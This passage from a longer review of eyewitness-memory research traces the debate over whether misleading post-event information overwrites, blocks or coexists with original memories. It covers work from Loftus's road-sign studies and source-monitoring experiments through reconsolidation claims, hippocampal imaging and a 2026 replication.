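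Some of the correlation is probably an artefact. The size of the loss is the control score minus the misled score, so a control group that does well by luck will also appear to show a large loss. Payne and colleagues argued that luck alone would also produce many large differences in the opposite direction, and the published results contain few of these. That is a good argument for a real loss on average, but a weaker one for a loss that grows with control accuracy, because a constant loss combined with luck would produce a similar pattern.

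### When the loss appears and when it goes away

A drop on the modified test can come from overwriting or blocking, but only a blocked memory should become available again later. Two groups of researchers varied the time before the test and found opposite patterns. The psychologist Carla Chandler showed people photographs of nature scenes and then similar scenes, and asked them to choose between the original scene and a new one. Belli, Windschitl and colleagues (1992), in *Detecting Memory Impairment With a Modified Test Procedure*, gave 288 people a false verbal account of items that had appeared in the centre of the slides. The table shows averages calculated from the results that Payne and colleagues list, without the one short-interval experiment in which people scored 94% in both conditions.

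| Experiments | Time before the test | Control | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler (1991) | An hour or less | 82% | 74% |
| Chandler (1991) | A day or more | 79% | 78% |
| Belli and colleagues | 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| Belli and colleagues | 5 to 7 days | 78% | 69% |

In Chandler's experiments, people who had seen similar scenes at first remembered the originals worse than the control group did, but this difference had disappeared by 48 hours. Forgetting in the control group does not fully explain the change, because people who had seen the similar scenes scored higher after the long interval than after the short one. This suggests that their memories had become easier to retrieve.

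Belli and his colleagues found a loss only after several days, and suggested that people have to forget some of the event before a false detail can do damage. Payne and colleagues pointed out that the experimenters had also shown each slide for 0.3 seconds in the short condition and five seconds in the long one, to keep scores from being too high after 15 minutes or too low after a week. People who see a slide so briefly may store quite different things about it, so the delay may not be the reason for the difference.

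The recovery Chandler found is good evidence that similar scenes can block a memory without destroying it. But her participants saw similar pictures, not a false account of what they had seen, and people in such experiments usually know that the later pictures are different from the earlier ones. Windschitl (1996), in *Memory for Faces*, asked whether that knowledge matters. In his example, a witness to a heroic act sees the wrong man's photograph above the hero's name in the next day's newspaper. If she believes the photograph shows the hero, she might revise her memory of his face to fit it. If she notices that it shows someone else, she might store a separate memory, which could interfere with the original but not change it.

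Windschitl showed people a series of faces, followed by similar ones. He told some participants that the later faces were the same as the first and others that they were different. On a modified test soon afterwards, both groups were worse at recognising the original faces, but after 48 hours neither group showed a loss. Even people who had been successfully misled recovered, contrary to the prediction that prompted the experiments. This comes closer than Chandler's work to the situation of a witness who believes a false account, although the later material was similar faces rather than written statements.

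Later work on Chandler's procedure gave mixed results. Cybenko (2011), in *Interference in a Modified Recognition Task*, compared interference from later material with interference from earlier material. Earlier material cannot overwrite a memory that has not yet formed, so if it harms that memory, the two must be competing. Her first two experiments, which followed Chandler's method, found strong interference from later images and none from earlier ones, as overwriting would predict. When she used words or showed the interfering material more often, she found interference in both directions. She concluded that overwriting cannot be the only cause. That is reasonable for her materials as a whole, but competition among words or repeated material does not prove that competition caused the loss in the first two experiments.

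### Blocking and overwriting after the pooled result

The small size of the pooled loss rules out the idea that a false account routinely replaces what people saw, though overwriting could still happen to a minority. Blocking should also produce only a small loss, since seeing the hammer on the test may bring back a blocked memory. It should therefore do more damage when people have to recall an item without seeing it. Payne and colleagues noted this pattern in experiments with word pairs, where later learning harms recall much more than recognition. They also mentioned a new study by Belli and three colleagues that found a misinformation effect on a recall test. But the 1987 recall tests by Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis had found no such effect when the question excluded the false item as an answer.

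The loss that Belli and his colleagues found after five to seven days is the result that best supports overwriting, because it affected memories of an event that a later account had contradicted and was still present at the test. Blocking also explains it, since an old, faded memory of a hammer may compete poorly with a recent memory of a screwdriver. Windschitl accepted that this explanation could not be ruled out, however long the loss lasted.

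## Source confusion and the activation account (1989 to 1998)

Most experimenters so far had asked people what was in the slides, not where they had come across each detail, so the experimenters could not tell whether a misled witness believed she had seen a screwdriver. In the late 1980s the psychologists Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson argued that whether people are misled depends on how they judge where a memory comes from. They called this judgement source monitoring.

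### How people judge where a memory comes from

In Johnson's theory, people work out the source of a memory from its qualities and from what is plausible. Memories of things seen tend to contain perceptual detail, such as the hammer's colour and its position in the bag. Context also helps, as when the witness remembers holding a sheet of paper when she came across the mention of the screwdriver. If she remembers neither perceptual detail nor context, she can still reason that a burglar would probably carry a screwdriver, so she probably saw one.

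Perceptual detail can mislead people who picture what they read. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes a 1979 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues showed people pictures several times and also asked them to imagine the same pictures. People with good visual imagery were worse at separating the pictures they had seen from those they had imagined. A reader who vividly imagines the screwdriver may later have a memory with a colour and a shape, much like her memories of the slides.

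Ayers and Reder (1998), in *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect*, distinguish a witness who has forgotten the source of a detail from one who doesn't try to remember it. The first must infer where the suggested screwdriver came from, and may infer wrongly. Because "screwdriver" feels familiar, the second says she saw it. Asking for the source can correct the second witness's mistake, but it can't restore a source that the first has forgotten.

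### Asking for the source

In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture of a cluttered office, followed by a description that was either accurate or mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Half the participants then answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The other half said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The false description misled people on the yes/no test but not on the source test.

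Lindsay and Johnson's yes/no question may have invited the errors, because people could rely on the text to say that an object had been "present in the picture." The options on the source test may also have acted as a warning that some objects had appeared only in the text. In a second experiment, they asked whether people remembered seeing each object, removed the possible warning, and got the same result.

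They had given people the text straight after the picture and tested them soon afterwards, when the text was still easy to remember. Nuest repeated the experiment with a week's delay, and the source test still prevented the effect. People with better visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also more easily misled by the false description, as one would expect if they had pictured the objects while reading.

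These results show that many people who said yes knew, or could work out, that they had only read about the object. The experiments provide no evidence about memory impairment, because the false objects did not replace any original items.

Zaragoza and Koshmider, who had objected that a confident answer need not be a memory of seeing something, also published an experiment on the question in 1989. Participants saw the office theft, read a misleading narrative and then looked at test slides. For each slide, they could answer that they had seen the item or had only read about it. If they remembered neither source, they could answer that it was consistent or inconsistent with their memory of the theft. Both immediately and a day later, participants claimed to have seen the misleading items no more often than new ones, but they were less likely to call the misleading items inconsistent with their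 memory.

Zaragoza and Koshmider's result suggests that misled people often accept a detail without believing that they saw it. Ayers and Reder point out that this reading assumes that people who answered "consistent" would have claimed to recognise the item on an ordinary test. Some of them might have rejected it with low confidence instead, and nobody had compared the two tests in one experiment.

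### When people believe that they saw the suggested detail

In 1994 Zaragoza and Lane found conditions in which people make sincere source errors. Their false details were additions, such as a coat rack in a room that had none, so participants had no contradiction to notice and reason about. Some participants read a narrative containing these details. Others answered questions that presupposed them, or rearranged the narrative's scrambled sentences to match the order of the slides.

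People who answered the questions or unscrambled the sentences claimed more often to have seen the false details than people who only read the narrative. Both tasks require people to think back to the slides while processing the false detail, and Zaragoza and Lane suggested that they may form an image of the coat rack as they do so. When people wrongly claimed to have seen an item, they chose "definitely yes" 57% of the time for suggested items, compared with 35% for items that had not been suggested.

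More than two-thirds of these errors came from people who said they had both seen and read about the item. They remembered reading about a coat rack and also believed, wrongly, that one had been in the slides. Asking about the source therefore can't correct everyone, because correctly remembering reading about the coat rack doesn't rule out having seen it too.

Recalling a false detail can also strengthen the belief that it was in the slides. Roediger, Jacoby and McDermott showed people slides, gave them a misleading police report, and then tested their recall twice, two days apart. On the first test, people could answer some questions from either source but had to answer others from the slides alone. On the second, they had to use only the slides. People who gave a false detail on the first test repeated it on the second about three-quarters of the time, under either instruction. When either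 source was allowed, some people had presumably known at first that the detail came from the report. People who produce a detail once probably remember it well anyway, so the repetition isn't due only to having said it before.

### Telling people that the narrative was wrong

A person who wants to please the experimenter has a reason to report a screwdriver whether or not she thinks she saw one. In 1990 Lindsay removed this reason by telling people, before the test, that anything they remembered from the narrative was wrong. Anyone who remembered that the screwdriver came from the narrative then had a reason to leave it out. Lindsay took the method from Larry Jacoby, who called it the logic of opposition because the instruction opposes the influence that the experimenter wants to measure. If people still report the screwdriver more often than in the control condition, they have probably mistaken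 its source.

As Ayers and Reder describe the experiment, everyone saw slides with a recorded commentary and then heard a recorded description that contained the false details. In the difficult condition, this description followed immediately, in the same voice, and people had to imagine each object. In the easy condition, it came 48 hours later, in a different voice and from a different part of the room, and people repeated the words in their heads. Both groups took the recall test 48 hours after the slides, answering questions about three misled items and three control items. The table shows how often they gave each kind of answer.

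| Source judgement | Items | Suggested detail | Original detail | Some other detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Control | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Easy | Misled | 13% | 39% | 39% |
| Difficult | Control | 9% | 51% | 27% |
| Difficult | Misled | 27% | 45% | 23% |

The false description raised reports of the suggested detail by 18 points in the difficult condition and by 3 points in the easy condition, compared with control items. Source confusion is the best explanation for the difference. People in both conditions had been told that the detail was wrong, so those who reported it were not complying with the experimenter. They probably weren't ignoring the instruction either, because people in the easy condition heard the same one and showed only a small increase. But Lindsay changed the delay, the voice, the place and the mental task at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped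 people to separate the sources.

The false description reduced correct recall of the original detail by 9 points in the easy condition and 6 points in the difficult one. In the difficult condition, some people may have remembered both details and reported the wrong one. In the easy condition, this could explain at most 3 of the 9 points, even if every additional report of a suggested detail replaced a correct answer.

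Avoiding the suggested detail can't explain the loss either, because people had to produce the answer themselves, and ruling out the screwdriver would have made them slightly more likely to guess the hammer. The loss of nine points out of 48 is about a fifth, similar to what Belli had estimated from yes/no questions. Lindsay concluded that misleading suggestions impair memory for what people saw, even when they know where the suggestions came from. The experiment does not distinguish between overwriting and blocking.

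Weingardt, Loftus and Lindsay used the same logic in a different form in 1995. After the slides and the narrative, they asked people to list examples of a category, such as tools, but to leave out anything they had seen in the slides. People could therefore list a screwdriver if they remembered only reading about it, but should omit it if they thought they had seen it. Misled people listed the suggested item less often than control participants did, although reading about it should have brought it to mind more easily. These omissions are hard to explain as a wish to give the experimenter the suggested answer, but people who trusted the narrative could also have left out the screwdriver because they inferred that it must have been in the slides.

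### Measuring impairment and source errors together

Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, tried to measure both processes by letting people report both memories. They based their test on one from Barnes and Underwood (1959), in which people who had learned two lists of word pairs could give the partners from both lists. A witness who remembers both the hammer she saw and the screwdriver from the narrative can report both, so trusting the narrative gives her no reason to leave out the hammer.

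In their first experiment, 72 students saw McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides of the office theft and read a narrative that contradicted the slides on two of four items. The students learned that the narrative was wrong about some things, then wrote down every detail they remembered about each item, whether from the slides or the narrative. They recalled the original detail 47.2% of the time in the control condition and 36.8% in the misled condition.

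Part of that gap came from guessing. A misled student could write "screwdriver" and feel that she had answered the question, while a control student with no memory of the item had to guess or leave a blank. To estimate the effect of guessing, Belli and colleagues ran the procedure with 36 people who saw slides without the critical items. Their guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time for control items and 2.8% for misled ones, so guessing could account for about 5 of the 10 percentage points.

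A later experiment with 288 students dealt with this by leaving half of the items out of each student's slides, so that the researchers could measure guessing and memory in the same people. The false narrative reduced reports of the original only for items that the slides had shown. Students also did no better when the narrative mentioned "a tool" than when it mentioned no tool. This answers the objection that a neutral mention improves memory in the control condition and so makes the misled condition look worse.

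The last experiment, with 64 students, replicated the effect using items that were about equally easy to remember. Forty students saw the critical items, and each answered questions about three control items and three misled items. They recalled the original detail in 52 of 120 control cases (43%) and 32 of 120 misled cases (27%). The other 24 students had not seen the items, and the narrative made no significant difference to their guesses.

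Students recalled the original detail in 32 of the misled cases, and in 24 of these they also wrote down the false one. Apart from a few lucky guesses, these students had both details in memory, which is direct evidence of coexistence. We can infer little from this about the students who reported only the false detail, since they might have lost the original or only failed to retrieve it.

Source errors were common too. In an experiment with 77 high-school students, Belli and colleagues asked separately what the slides had shown and what the story had mentioned. Students reported suggested details 103 times, and in 33 of those cases they said they had seen the detail in the slides. In 28 of the 33, they also correctly said it had been in the story. In those 28 cases they believed the two sources agreed, even though the experimenters had told them the story contained mistakes.

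Belli and colleagues accepted that a student with a vague memory of the hammer might be reluctant to report it beside a clearer memory of the screwdriver. Her standard for reporting would then have changed, but not her memory. In their other three experiments, they had asked people to write down anything they had even the slightest inkling of. That instruction makes such reluctance a less likely explanation but can't rule it out.

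In 1987, Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis had found no loss on a recall test whose wording excluded the false detail as an answer. Belli and colleagues suggested that a person who thinks of the screwdriver first may accept it and stop searching, but will keep searching until they find the hammer if the screwdriver is not a possible answer. This would also explain why misled people took longer on the modified test. On this explanation, the memory of the hammer survives in many of the people who fail to report it, and the size of the loss depends on whether the test leads them to stop early.

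### The false description before the scene

In another experiment published in 1989, Lindsay and Johnson reversed the usual order by having people read the misleading description before they saw the scene. People then took a yes/no test on what had been in the scene, and still wrongly accepted objects from the text. The text can't have overwritten their memory of the scene, because they read it first.

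According to Ayers and Reder, the effect was nearly as large when the misleading information came before the event as in the usual order. Overwriting is therefore hard to treat as the main cause of errors on yes/no tests, since people make about as many when it is impossible. Abeles and Morton point out that this doesn't prove overwriting never happens in the usual order. The reversed experiment measures whether people accept added objects, so it could fail to detect that a witness had lost her memory of a hammer.

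The result fits source confusion well. A person who has read about a mug in a bedroom and then looks at a bedroom full of objects may later find "mug" familiar and not check why. Abeles and Morton found the effect when the test used written words but not when it used photographs, and they argued that the strongest form of source monitoring cannot explain the difference. If people have lost the information that separates the two sources, the test format should not matter. A weaker version can explain it, because a photograph gives people perceptual detail to compare with their memory.

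### The activation account

Ayers and Reder wanted a single mechanism that could explain the source errors and the impairment. They used a model called SAC, for "source of activation confusion", which Reder and colleagues had developed for other memory tasks. It treats memory as a network of linked concepts, such as "tool", "hammer" and "screwdriver". Each concept has a level of activation, which rises when a person encounters the concept and then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later.

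When the witness sees the hammer, she also stores an episode, a record of that encounter linked to the concept "hammer" and to features of the situation, such as the slides on the screen. Reading about the screwdriver creates a separate episode, linked to "screwdriver" and to the written text. The burglar's tool is now linked to two memories, and neither has changed the other.

At the test, the question about the tool sends a limited amount of activation along these links, and the stronger link receives more of it. The hammer therefore receives less activation than it would if the witness had never read about a screwdriver, so she recalls it more slowly or not at all. The same division of activation explains why people took longer to recognise a true fact about Napoleon after learning invented ones.

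The witness is aware of the concepts that become active but not of the links that activated them. When "screwdriver" comes to mind, she has to infer why. If enough activation reaches the features of the reading episode, she remembers the text and can discount the screwdriver. If the link to that episode is weak, or if she answers before looking for it, she only knows that a screwdriver feels familiar and fits the scene, and she may conclude that she saw it.

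An invented calculation shows how timing matters. Suppose the strength of each link is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since the person encountered the item, so that an item is half as strong after 40 minutes as after 10. The hammer's share of the activation is its strength divided by the combined strength of the hammer and the screwdriver.

| When the witness takes the test | Hammer's share of the activation |
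|---|---|
| Control condition, with no competing tool | 100% |
| 15 minutes after the slides and 5 minutes after the account | 37% |
| 2 days after the slides, with the account 10 minutes after them | 50% |
| A week after the slides and 10 minutes after the account | 3% |

People are more likely to choose the original hammer after two days than after 15 minutes because, although both memories have faded, the later memory of the screwdriver is no longer much fresher. Ayers and Reder use this reasoning to explain Windschitl's experiments with faces. When the delay increased from 45 minutes to 48 hours, recognition of the original faces fell from 74.8% to 69.1% in the control group. Among people who had seen similar faces in between, it rose from 63.2% to 68.6%, which would not happen if the similar faces had overwritten the originals.

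The last row of the table may explain why the 1992 experiments by Belli and colleagues seemed to show the opposite, with a loss only after several days. Belli and colleagues noted that in such experiments the false detail may come closer to the test than to the event, which makes it much easier to retrieve than the original. This would also apply to Loftus's 1978 road-sign experiment, in which false information did more damage when given just before the test than when given just after the slides. Because the delay since the false account matters as well as the delay since the event, studies that vary only the total time can seem to contradict each other.

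The activation account also differs from blocking, which Ayers and Reder define narrowly as the most recent memory interfering with an older one. Under that definition, a false description given before the scene should do no harm, because the scene is more recent. The activation account allows an effect in either order, because the earlier description is still active to some degree. A looser version of blocking, in which any strong memory can compete with a weaker one, would make the same prediction. Ayers and Reder accept that their model would count as blocking in that sense.

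Competition should therefore impair recall of the suggested detail as well as the original one. Belli and colleagues tested this and found that people who had seen the original item were no less able to recall the suggested one. They thought this was because the suggested items were much easier to remember, with recall of 71% and 75.5% in the two largest tests of the idea, compared with 32% and 35% for the original items. This explanation is consistent with the model, in which a weak link takes little activation from a strong one, but their data did not positively support the prediction.

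Lindsay's 1990 results fit the account more closely. In the easy condition, people had just heard the false description and could remember where it came from, so they did not report its details. But the extra link still took activation away from the original, so people recalled it less well. In the difficult condition, the link between the false detail and its source had weakened over two days, so people also reported the detail as something they had seen.

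Ayers and Reder also use the model to explain why people in the easy condition gave more answers that were neither the original nor the suggested detail. They attribute this to interference from the false detail, whereas Lindsay attributed it to a greater willingness to guess. The difference between the two conditions was 16 points for misled items, but 9 points for control items, which had no false detail to interfere. Most of the difference for misled items must therefore have another cause.

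Janet Metcalfe's CHARM, published in 1990, was the only other formal model that Ayers and Reder knew of. It represents alteration by superimposing the later item on the original in a single blended memory. In six simulations of the modified test, the blend did not reduce accuracy. An unimpaired score on that test is therefore not in itself evidence against an altered memory, as Loftus and colleagues had argued in 1985 when they said the test could miss blends. But the model has difficulty explaining the small loss that Payne and colleagues found when they pooled the experiments, and the recovery that Windschitl found after two days.

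Ayers and Reder had not yet fitted their model to any misinformation data. They showed that its assumptions predict the direction of the effects, but not that it predicts how large each one should be. In the simple calculation above, the hammer's share never rises above half, so some loss should remain after two days, whereas Windschitl found almost none. The model also doesn't determine whether a person will answer from familiarity or search for the source. Ayers and Reder have to assume that a yes/no question encourages the quick answer and a source question the careful one. They proposed testing this assumption by making people wait before answering yes or no, which should reduce the errors if they come from haste.

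## Reactivated memories, brain traces and the repeated stop-sign study (2003 to 2026)

On the activation account, a false narrative adds a competing memory without weakening the memory of the hammer. Since 2003, researchers have looked for signs that the narrative can make the hammer harder to recall even without that competition, or alter the memory while it is open to change. They have also used brain imaging to look for traces of both the original and the false detail. In 2026, Loftus and five colleagues repeated the stop-sign study.

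### Suppression

Suppression is a form of coexistence in which one memory weakens access to another. When the witness reads about the screwdriver, or thinks of it, the hammer becomes harder to recall and stays that way for some time. Under simple competition, the hammer is hard to recall only while the screwdriver keeps coming to mind, so a question that cues only the hammer should bring it back. If the memory of the hammer is suppressed, it should be hard to recall even with that question. Both explanations assume that the hammer is still in memory.

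Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall proposed suppression as a cause of the misinformation effect in 2003. They examined how the effect depends on warnings and on how accessible the false detail is (how readily it comes to mind). Bulevich, Gordon and colleagues (2022) cite them for the finding that warnings work less well against highly accessible false details.

A warning gives witnesses much less reason to defer to the account, so errors that persist after one are better evidence of a memory problem. But suppression is not the only possible cause. The screwdriver may come to mind and block the hammer while the witness answers, or it may feel so familiar that she thinks she saw it. A question that rules out the screwdriver as an answer is a better test. Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis asked such questions in 1987 and found no loss, which counts against suppression as a strong and general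 effect.

### Recalling the event first

Real witnesses often describe what they saw to an emergency operator or a police officer before they hear anyone else's version. Recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later, which psychologists call the testing effect, so an early interview should protect a witness. In Loftus's 1977 experiments on the green car, people who answered a question about the car's colour before hearing that it was blue were less likely to report blue afterwards.

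Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, expected the same and found the opposite. They showed 36 students the first episode of the television thriller *24*. Half the students then answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe), while the others played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone heard a recap of the episode. It repeated eight of the 24 details correctly, left out eight and changed eight, for example replacing the syringe with a rag with chloroform on it. All the students then answered the 24 questions, trying to report only what the video had shown.

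Students who had taken the early test reported the false details about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. Because they also gave fewer other wrong answers, their correct answers must have fallen by less than 20 points, probably by about 14. The two groups did about equally well on details the recap had left out (65% and 62%), so the early test alone had not damaged their memory. Sixty older adults, averaging about 73 years old, showed a similar rise in false reports. Researchers now call this result retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

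Chan and colleagues considered two explanations. The early test might have helped the students learn the recap, since psychologists had known since the 1970s that a test on one word list helps people learn the next. Or recalling the syringe might have made the memory of it easier to disturb. To compare the two, they repeated the experiment with 48 students, who could write down everything they remembered about each question, whatever its source, as in Belli and colleagues' 1994 study. If the early test had improved learning of the recap, students should report more false details and just as many correct ones. If it had made the original memory easier to disturb, they should report fewer correct ones.

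The early test raised reports of the false details by 21 points and left correct reports almost unchanged, at 54% compared with 52%. This clearly supports the explanation that the test helped people learn the false details. Chan and colleagues argued that correct reports barely changed because two effects offset each other, since the test should have strengthened the memory of the syringe before the recap weakened it. They compared misled details with control details within each group and concluded that the recalled details had become more open to interference. That is possible, but a false detail that people have learned better also competes more strongly with the original, so a larger gap between misled and control details does not show that the original memory was more fragile.

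### Better learning of the false account

If the damage depends on recalling the syringe, people who recall other parts of the episode should escape it. *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) tested this with 89 students and the same episode. Before the false narrative, one group answered the questions that would appear on the final test, and another answered related questions about other details. For example, an early question might be how many joints a mother had found in her daughter's room, and the final question where in the room she had found them. A third group took no early test. The table shows how each group answered the final questions on which the narrative had misled them.

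| Early test | Correct detail | False detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 19% |
| Related questions | 61% | 32% |
| The same questions | 50% | 37% |

The related questions raised false reports almost as much as the identical ones, although students who answered them did not have to recall the details that the narrative changed. The rise in false reports therefore does not require reactivating a particular memory. Correct answers fell significantly only after the identical questions, as expected if recalling a detail exposes it to damage. But when Gordon and Thomas later let people report both versions, the early test did not reduce reports of the original, so the drop in correct answers probably came from competition between the two details.

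Gordon and Thomas also timed students as they read the narrative sentence by sentence. An early test made them spend longer on sentences with misleading details than on neutral ones. In follow-up work from 2015, people who had answered an early question correctly spent longer on the sentence that contradicted their answer. This complicates the finding by Tousignant and colleagues that slow readers were more likely to notice a false detail and resist it. A reader who slows down because a sentence relates to a question she has just answered may also learn the false detail more thoroughly. Early-tested people who later reported a false detail had spent more time on its sentence than those who gave some other wrong answer.

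In the *24* study, as in the later experiments, people usually heard or read the false detail once. Gordon and Thomas (2017), *The forward effects of testing on eyewitness memory*, was the first study of this effect to ask some people directly what the narrative had mentioned. They concluded that the early test improved memory for the narrative and helped people tell which details came from the event and which from the narrative. An early test can therefore look harmful when the final question is about the event and helpful when it is about the narrative. Reviewing the earlier studies, they reported that an early test always increases reports of the false detail but only sometimes reduces reports of the original.

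The kind of early test also matters. People who freely recalled an event, or completed a structured written interview about it, were no more susceptible to later misinformation than people who had done neither, and in one study they were less so. A witness can learn from specific questions, but not from free recall, which details she will be asked about next, so she pays attention when a later narrative answers those questions.

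### Can recall reopen a memory?

A false account could change the original memory through reconsolidation, in which the brain stores a recalled memory again. A new memory is fragile at first and becomes stable over time, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. In animal experiments, notably one by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux in 2000, recalling a stable memory made it fragile again. Until the brain has stored it again, interference can weaken or change it. A false account could therefore overwrite the memory of a witness who had just described the burglar's tool, but not that of a witness who had not thought about it for a week.

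The 2009 experiments were a poor test of this idea because the students heard the false recap within about an hour of seeing the episode. Consolidation normally takes hours or days, so the memory may not have been stable to begin with. Chan and LaPaglia corrected this in *Impairing Existing Declarative Memory in Humans by Disrupting Reconsolidation* (2013), which remains the strongest modern case for altering an original memory. ("Declarative" memory is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall.)

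In the basic procedure, described in National Geographic's *When Memories Are Remembered, They Can Be Rewritten*, 146 people watched the episode of *24* and then either answered questions about it or played Tetris. Twenty minutes later they heard a recap in which the terrorist used a stun gun instead of a syringe, and five minutes after that they judged statements about the episode true or false. The statements left out the recap's false details, so people could not make a mistake just by agreeing that there had been a stun gun. Chan and LaPaglia reported six experiments. The table shows when the recap made people worse at recognising the original details.

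| What the experimenters did | Loss of the original detail |
|---|---|
| Questions about the episode, then the false recap 20 minutes later | Yes |
| Tetris in place of the questions | No |
| Questions 48 hours after the episode, then the false recap soon afterwards | Yes |
| 48 hours between the questions and the false recap | No |
| A recap that put the false detail into a different story | No |
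| Final test a day after the recap | Yes |

The loss occurred even for details that people had got right on the first questions. They had remembered these details 20 minutes before they heard the false version, which rules out here an objection made since 1985, that misled witnesses never noticed the original. The timing is the main argument for reconsolidation. In Iowa State University's *Mental block* (2013), Chan explained that new information can easily interfere with a recalled memory for a limited period, but should do no harm once the memory is stable again.

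Competition between two intact memories could also explain many of the results in the table. If early questions help people learn the recap, that benefit may well have faded after 48 hours, and the stun gun would then compete less with the original detail. A false detail from a different story would not compete either, because it has little to do with a question about this one. The loss lasted a day but may not have been permanent, since Windschitl's participants recovered their memory of the original faces only after 48 hours. Chan also suspected that people resist the change if they notice that the recap is wrong, which is consistent with reconsolidation but also with almost every other explanation.

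Rindal, DeFranco and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactivating a Witnessed Memory Increase Its Susceptibility to Impairment*, challenged Chan and LaPaglia's true-or-false test. They used new materials and the modified test that Maria Zaragoza, a member of the team, had devised with McCloskey. As in earlier work, people who recalled the event before reading the false version reported more false details. But recalling the event first did not make them worse at choosing between the original item and a new one. The team did reproduce the loss with Chan and LaPaglia's true-or-false statements, but argued that those statements do not permit clear conclusions about memory impairment.

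McCloskey and Zaragoza objected to the soft-drink questions on the grounds that people may deny the original item because they assume there was only one. People may reject the syringe for the same reason, and more of them will do so after early questions than after Tetris, because early questions help people learn the recap. Chan and LaPaglia's result could therefore come entirely from better learning of the false account.

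The modified test can miss a modest loss of the original memory. A person who answered correctly on the first test can also choose the same item on the last because she remembers giving that answer. Rindal and colleagues therefore cast serious doubt on the evidence for alteration, but they did not show that alteration never happens.

Attempts to find reconsolidation in other kinds of human memory have not strengthened the case for it. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* reports experiments with pairs of pictures and with stories, in which people were reminded of some of the earlier material before they learned something that might interfere with it. Counting earlier work by the same group, six experiments found no extra harm to memory from the reminder. *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) describes repeated failures to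 reproduce a landmark human result on learned finger movements, which Chan and colleagues had cited in 2009 to support their idea.

The evidence is better for conditioned fear. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which a drug given after recall removed people's startle response to a signal they had learned to fear, but they still expected the unpleasant event that had followed the signal. The memory of a burglar's tool is much more like this knowledge of what to expect than like the startle response, and whether memories of that kind reconsolidate remains controversial.

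### Two traces in the hippocampus

If the original memory survives in a person who reports the false detail, brain scans might show some sign of it. Early imaging studies measured how active parts of the brain were at each stage. A review, *False memories in forensic psychology*, describes a study in which activity in the left hippocampus and a neighbouring area, during both the event and the false version, predicted which version people later chose. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, is essential for forming memories of events, but its level of activity doesn't show what a person is remembering.

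Shao, Li and colleagues, including Loftus, compared patterns of brain activity instead in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (2023). They scanned 57 students in Beijing as the students looked at eight stories, such as the theft of a mobile phone, each told in 50 pictures. Three hours later, also in the scanner, the students read narratives with false details. A day later they chose among the original detail, the false one and a new one. They picked the false detail 42% of the time and the new one 14%.

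One picture showed a man taking a blue candy box, and the narrative later said the box was red. Shao and colleagues measured how closely the hippocampal pattern when people read that sentence resembled the pattern when they viewed that picture. They compared this with its average resemblance to the patterns for the other 49 pictures in the story. A closer match with the right picture suggests that the reader was reactivating something specific to that picture. They made the same comparison between the event and the test, and between the reading and the test. Three explanations of a wrong answer predict different results.

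| Explanation of the false answer | Event matches reading | Event matches test | Reading matches test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original was never stored or was lost before the reading | No | No | Yes |
| The false detail replaced the original | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both memories are present at the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When students chose the false detail, the researchers found all three matches. They concluded that the hippocampus held traces of both the event and the later account, and that false memories arise when the two compete. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in monitoring and control, rose with the strength of the false trace and fell with the strength of the original one. Shao and colleagues suggest that this region was dealing with the conflict, but they found the pattern in an exploratory whole-brain search and say it needs to be replicated.

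These matches are evidence that the narrative does not wipe out everything connected with the event, but they are much weaker evidence that the particular detail survived. The analysis compared one scene with the other scenes in the story, so a match shows that the student's brain responded to the test question in a way that fitted the scene with the man and the candy box. It does not show that the student still remembered the box as blue. The overwriting view requires only the colour to change. Someone whose memory now contained a red box would still remember the man, the shop and what he did with the box, and could produce the same match.

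Even when students correctly chose the original detail, the scans showed no reliable match in the hippocampus between the event and the test. At least some of these students had evidently remembered the detail, and Shao and colleagues found signs of the original information in the parietal cortex. If the hippocampal match can be missing when people remember a detail, it is a doubtful guide to whether they still have the detail when they report a false one. The figures are also averages over many answers, so they are compatible with some students having lost the original and others having kept it.

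The test may have contributed as well, because its wording could bring the scene to mind afresh. Shao and colleagues argue that this would have affected misled and control details equally, whereas the match between reading and test was stronger for false answers than for correct ones. Their argument supports a trace of the false account more than a trace of the original, for which the difference between true and false answers in the hippocampus was not significant. They recommend a recall test that does not describe the scene.

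Comparing people who saw different versions of a scene is a better way to separate the detail from the scene. *Shared memories of event details in the human brain are altered*, an imaging study from July 2026, tested whether two people's brain patterns were more alike when both had seen the same version than when they had seen different ones. Among people who later shared a false memory, it found patterns specific to the detail in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the top and middle of the frontal lobe, as they took in the misinformation. Making the same comparison for the original detail during the final test would bear directly on whether misinformation overwrites the original memory.

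### The road signs again

In July 2026 Wiechert and colleagues published the first part of their answer to a question the 1978 experiments left open. Their paper reports three online experiments and repeats the largest of the original five, in which Loftus and colleagues varied when people read about the wrong sign.

In the first session of the new version, participants watched a car accident that the researchers had made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In the second session they read statements, supposedly from other witnesses, that mentioned the right traffic sign, the wrong one or none. They then chose between two signs, and misled participants chose the correct one less often than the control group. The basic effect thus appeared again half a century later, with a different medium and with participants using their own computers instead of visiting a laboratory.

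The second experiment dealt with demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what answer the experimenter wants. Wiechert and colleagues kept the procedure but offered four signs instead of two, and had participants bet points according to their confidence, much as Benzing had done in 1985. The bets gave participants a reason to choose the sign they believed they had seen. The effect was smaller but still present, and the researchers concluded that demand explains only part of it.

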